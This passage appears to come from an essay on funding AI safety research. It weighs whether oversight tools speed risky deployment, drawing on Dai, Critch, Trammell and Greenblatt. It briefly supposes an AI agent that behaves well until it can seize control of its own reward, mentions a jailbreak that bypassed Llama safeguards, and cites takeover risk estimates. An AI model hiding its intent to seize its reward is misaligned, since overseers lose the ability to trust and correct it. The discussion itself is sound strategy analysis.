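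Wei Dai (2025) makes a more general argument against some safety research in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Dai assumes that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while such a problem remains unsolved. For most companies, one example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. Leaders overlook illegible problems or find them too obscure, so they may deploy a system without solving them.

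If Dai is right, solving a problem that leaders can see brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the ones they can't. Suppose a visible problem will take four years to solve and a hidden one six. A company will deploy as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. A funder could change this in several ways:

| What the funder does | Company deploys | Hidden problem solved |
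|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Speeds up work on the visible problem by two years | Year 2 | Year 6 |
| Speeds up work on the hidden problem by two years | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Convinces leaders that the hidden problem matters | Year 6 | Year 6 |

The grant for the visible problem doubles the time people live with a system whose hidden problem is unsolved. Convincing leaders that the hidden problem exists removes that period without any technical progress, which is why Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem. Dai adds that once leaders can see a problem, further work on it may become harmful if other problems are still hidden. A research group that convinces leaders of one problem should therefore consider moving on to those still hidden.

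Hidden problems are hard to illustrate because most readers will dismiss the examples. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes dangers that arise from interactions between people and AI systems. One reader of the original post thought most such problems could wait until after deployment if people could still correct the system. If that's right, Dai's argument is less worrying, though people would have to agree on who gets to correct the system.

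### Whether leaders would otherwise wait

The argument depends on leaders waiting for a solution, which several readers doubted they would do. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. One reader expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems.

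Companies may also delay a model over some problems but not others. Dai had felt uneasy when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A reader replied that Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how the model should behave. The reader argued that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec.

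Dai accepted that the argument could be narrowed to problems likely to delay deployment. This is the restraint condition from Trammell's model, applied to one problem at a time. In 2026, hacking was a stated reason for holding back both Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, so better safeguards against hacking may well bring a release forward. Work on a visible problem that isn't delaying deployment is much less likely to do so.

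A funder doesn't have to be certain which kind of problem a tool addresses. Suppose a tool will cut a company's total risk from 4% to 2% if the company isn't waiting for it. If the company is waiting, the tool will lead to a new release that raises total risk from 1% to 3%. With a 30% chance that the company is waiting, the tool lowers expected risk by 0.8 percentage points. It would raise expected risk only if that chance were above 50%.

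### Whether the argument proves too much

Some researchers think people have to solve visible problems before hidden ones. Christiano made this case for RLHF, since debate and other ambitious methods use the same techniques for learning from an expensive judge. Dai asks in response whether researchers could aim at still less visible problems that don't depend on such work.

Christiano's experience suggests that waiting is another answer. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have left RLHF to others for a while and lost little. A funder who supports work on a visible problem because it prepares for later research should therefore ask who is ready to do that research.

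Waiting also helps because researchers can study dangers more easily once they can reproduce them in real systems. But by then leaders can also see those dangers more easily. One reader warned that a rule against working on visible problems would keep researchers away just when their work became most productive.

Another objection is that this reasoning could rule out almost any good work. It seems to imply that nobody should make an improvement if people might respond badly to it, and few would accept that about seat belts. A reader added that a problem Dai makes visible is "at grave risk of being solved". Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could use the same defence, since their work also does harm only if someone deploys it badly or fails to secure it.

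The objection is correct that riskier deployment alone isn't enough reason to reject an oversight tool. The extra risk developers take would have to exceed the risk the tool removes, and studies of drivers and patients seldom find a response that large. Someone who opposes a project on these grounds should be able to name the deployment it would make possible and explain why that deployment would add more risk than the tool removes.

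Oversight research could also do harm even if it doesn't change what developers deploy. One reader thought that solutions to visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A funder can test whether a method makes the remaining errors harder to find.

### Who will use the work

Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that whether technical safety research is safe always depends on who uses it. For example, an AI system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous AI system. Critch added that advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies use them to ship products and to build better tools for their own developers. The only remedy Critch offered was for researchers to think through who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them.

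Critch's claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't help a funder much in judging a particular project. As one reader pointed out, work on obedience can still do good on average, especially in the view of someone who worries more about an AI system that nobody controls than about one that the wrong people control. The claim is most useful as a warning to researchers who assume a project is beneficial because it is labeled "safety".

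A 2026 post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that without regulation, only careful companies will adopt the extra checks that researchers recommend. The checks would slow these companies down, and investors would then favour reckless companies, whose stronger models would help them build the next generation even faster. Eventually, the most dangerous companies would lead the field.

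Dai worries that safety research will speed up deployment, whereas the concern in this post is that it will slow down the wrong companies. Both can happen, depending on the tool. A new test that finds more faults delays the companies that use it, while a cheap monitor that replaces slow manual checks lets them go faster. The post acknowledges that its case would be weaker if testing were cheaper or if customers preferred safer suppliers. It also notes that the leading companies have similar capabilities so far, despite their different attitudes to safety.

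The post recommends spending far more on lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, also from 2026, supports this by citing the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now, and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that slows AI down. Greenblatt now expects such an agreement to reduce the risk by less.

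Even Greenblatt's original figures don't show that the next grant should go to advocacy, because they compare two very different worlds. Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of such an agreement by 0.1 percentage points. By those figures, it would lower takeover risk by about 0.04 points. A research project that would lower the risk by 0.1 points with the same $10 million would be a better use of the money. Part of the agreement's benefit also comes from giving companies time to apply technical safety work, which someone still has to do.

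### What to fund

Trammell mainly advises favouring work that protects systems companies are about to deploy anyway. The ideal tool makes such a system much safer without doing the same for a more powerful one that the company is afraid to release. A monitor for coding agents that customers already use fits this description better than a safeguard designed to get a withheld model onto the market.

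This choice gives up some protection against the most dangerous systems. Trammell also points out that companies may already be working hard on the systems they are about to release, so a grant may only replace money they would have spent themselves. Work on more distant systems avoids some of that waste. A reasonable compromise is to fund tools for powerful models that companies already use internally, since those models can do harm now even if they are never released. But if a tool works well internally, the company may later decide to release the model because of it.

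Trammell also prefers areas where developers need a long time to respond to a safety improvement, so that people benefit from it for longer. But the greatest dangers may be in other areas. For example, a funder worried about models that companies have already trained and are waiting to release can expect those companies to respond quickly.

Developers' circumstances also affect how much extra risk they take when they get a better tool. If a tool helps most with very capable systems, Trammell's model predicts that developers who are content with life without AI will compensate more than developers who aren't. Trammell suggests that, if life without AI is better in the United States than in China, such a tool might lose more of its benefit when American developers use it. Contentment is a poor basis for choosing which company should get a tool, because nobody can measure how content a company's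 leaders are, and the company also has to be willing to use the tool.

A funder can avoid much of the problem by paying for work that reveals risk. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can show a company that its model is less safe than it thought, which gives it a reason to hold back. Public demonstrations can show governments the same thing. A reader of Critch's post often cites the example of BadLlama, which bypassed the safeguards on Meta's Llama models.

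But research that reveals a danger doesn't fix it, and can help the wrong people. Someone replied to the same reader's example that a company with bad intentions could use such research to defeat safeguards if nobody else knew about it. A demonstration may also advance AI in general. In a thought experiment from the discussion of Christiano's post, researchers want to show an AI agent behaving well until it can seize control of its own reward. To make this realistic, they reward the agent for exploring, and so discover a better way to train capable agents. An evaluation that finds nothing may also reassure a company more than it should.

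### What to publish

A tool loses more of its benefit when developers think it works better than it does, so Trammell favours work whose benefit people don't overestimate. In theory, the best improvement would be one that developers never noticed, but they usually have to know about a tool to use it.

Researchers can report an oversight tool's limits as prominently as its successes. For a critique model, they can state how many flaws reviewers still miss with its help, as well as how many more they catch. A reader of Trammell's article suggested that researchers should correct people who greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk.

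This brings researchers less attention and may leave the tool with fewer users. It would be a mistake to go further and make a tool sound worse than it is. A company that underrates a good monitor may never install it, and if it catches researchers understating their results, it will have less reason to believe their warnings.

Researchers can also state the possible side effects of their work in their papers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika provide 15 questions for this purpose. The questions include how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and how it could hasten dangerous AI.

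One of their completed examples covers adversarial training, which makes a model more resistant to inputs designed to fool it. According to the sheet, the method also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training much more expensive, so a company under pressure may not use it. Another example covers a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. According to that sheet, the researchers also made a popular software library run more efficiently, which helps general AI research a little.

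Other researchers have since used the same questions. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) warns that better models of human feedback could make AI more capable and bring the danger sooner. *SuperHF* (2023) describes an alternative to RLHF that improved safety scores with no significant change in capabilities. But the method is also much easier to implement, and the paper notes that RLHF's difficulty may have kept it within large AI companies. A capability test on one model would not reveal the risk that an easier method will spread more widely.

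These statements are mostly about faster progress and wider access, and seldom cover how a company might change its decisions. One exception is a warning from a team that developed a way to read and control a model's internal states. They wrote that people might become less concerned about deceptive AI, and that developers or countries might then race harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention the fear that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They answered in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort yet, and that researchers should watch for this problem later.

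Companies now hold models back, so the sheet could also include the question "Which deployments that companies currently reject would this tool make acceptable to them?" An oversight researcher could answer by naming the kind of system, the company's stated reason for waiting, and how well the tool works on that system. This takes little time, but researchers have an interest in making their work look harmless. Before deciding on the grant, a funder could also ask someone outside the project to answer the question.
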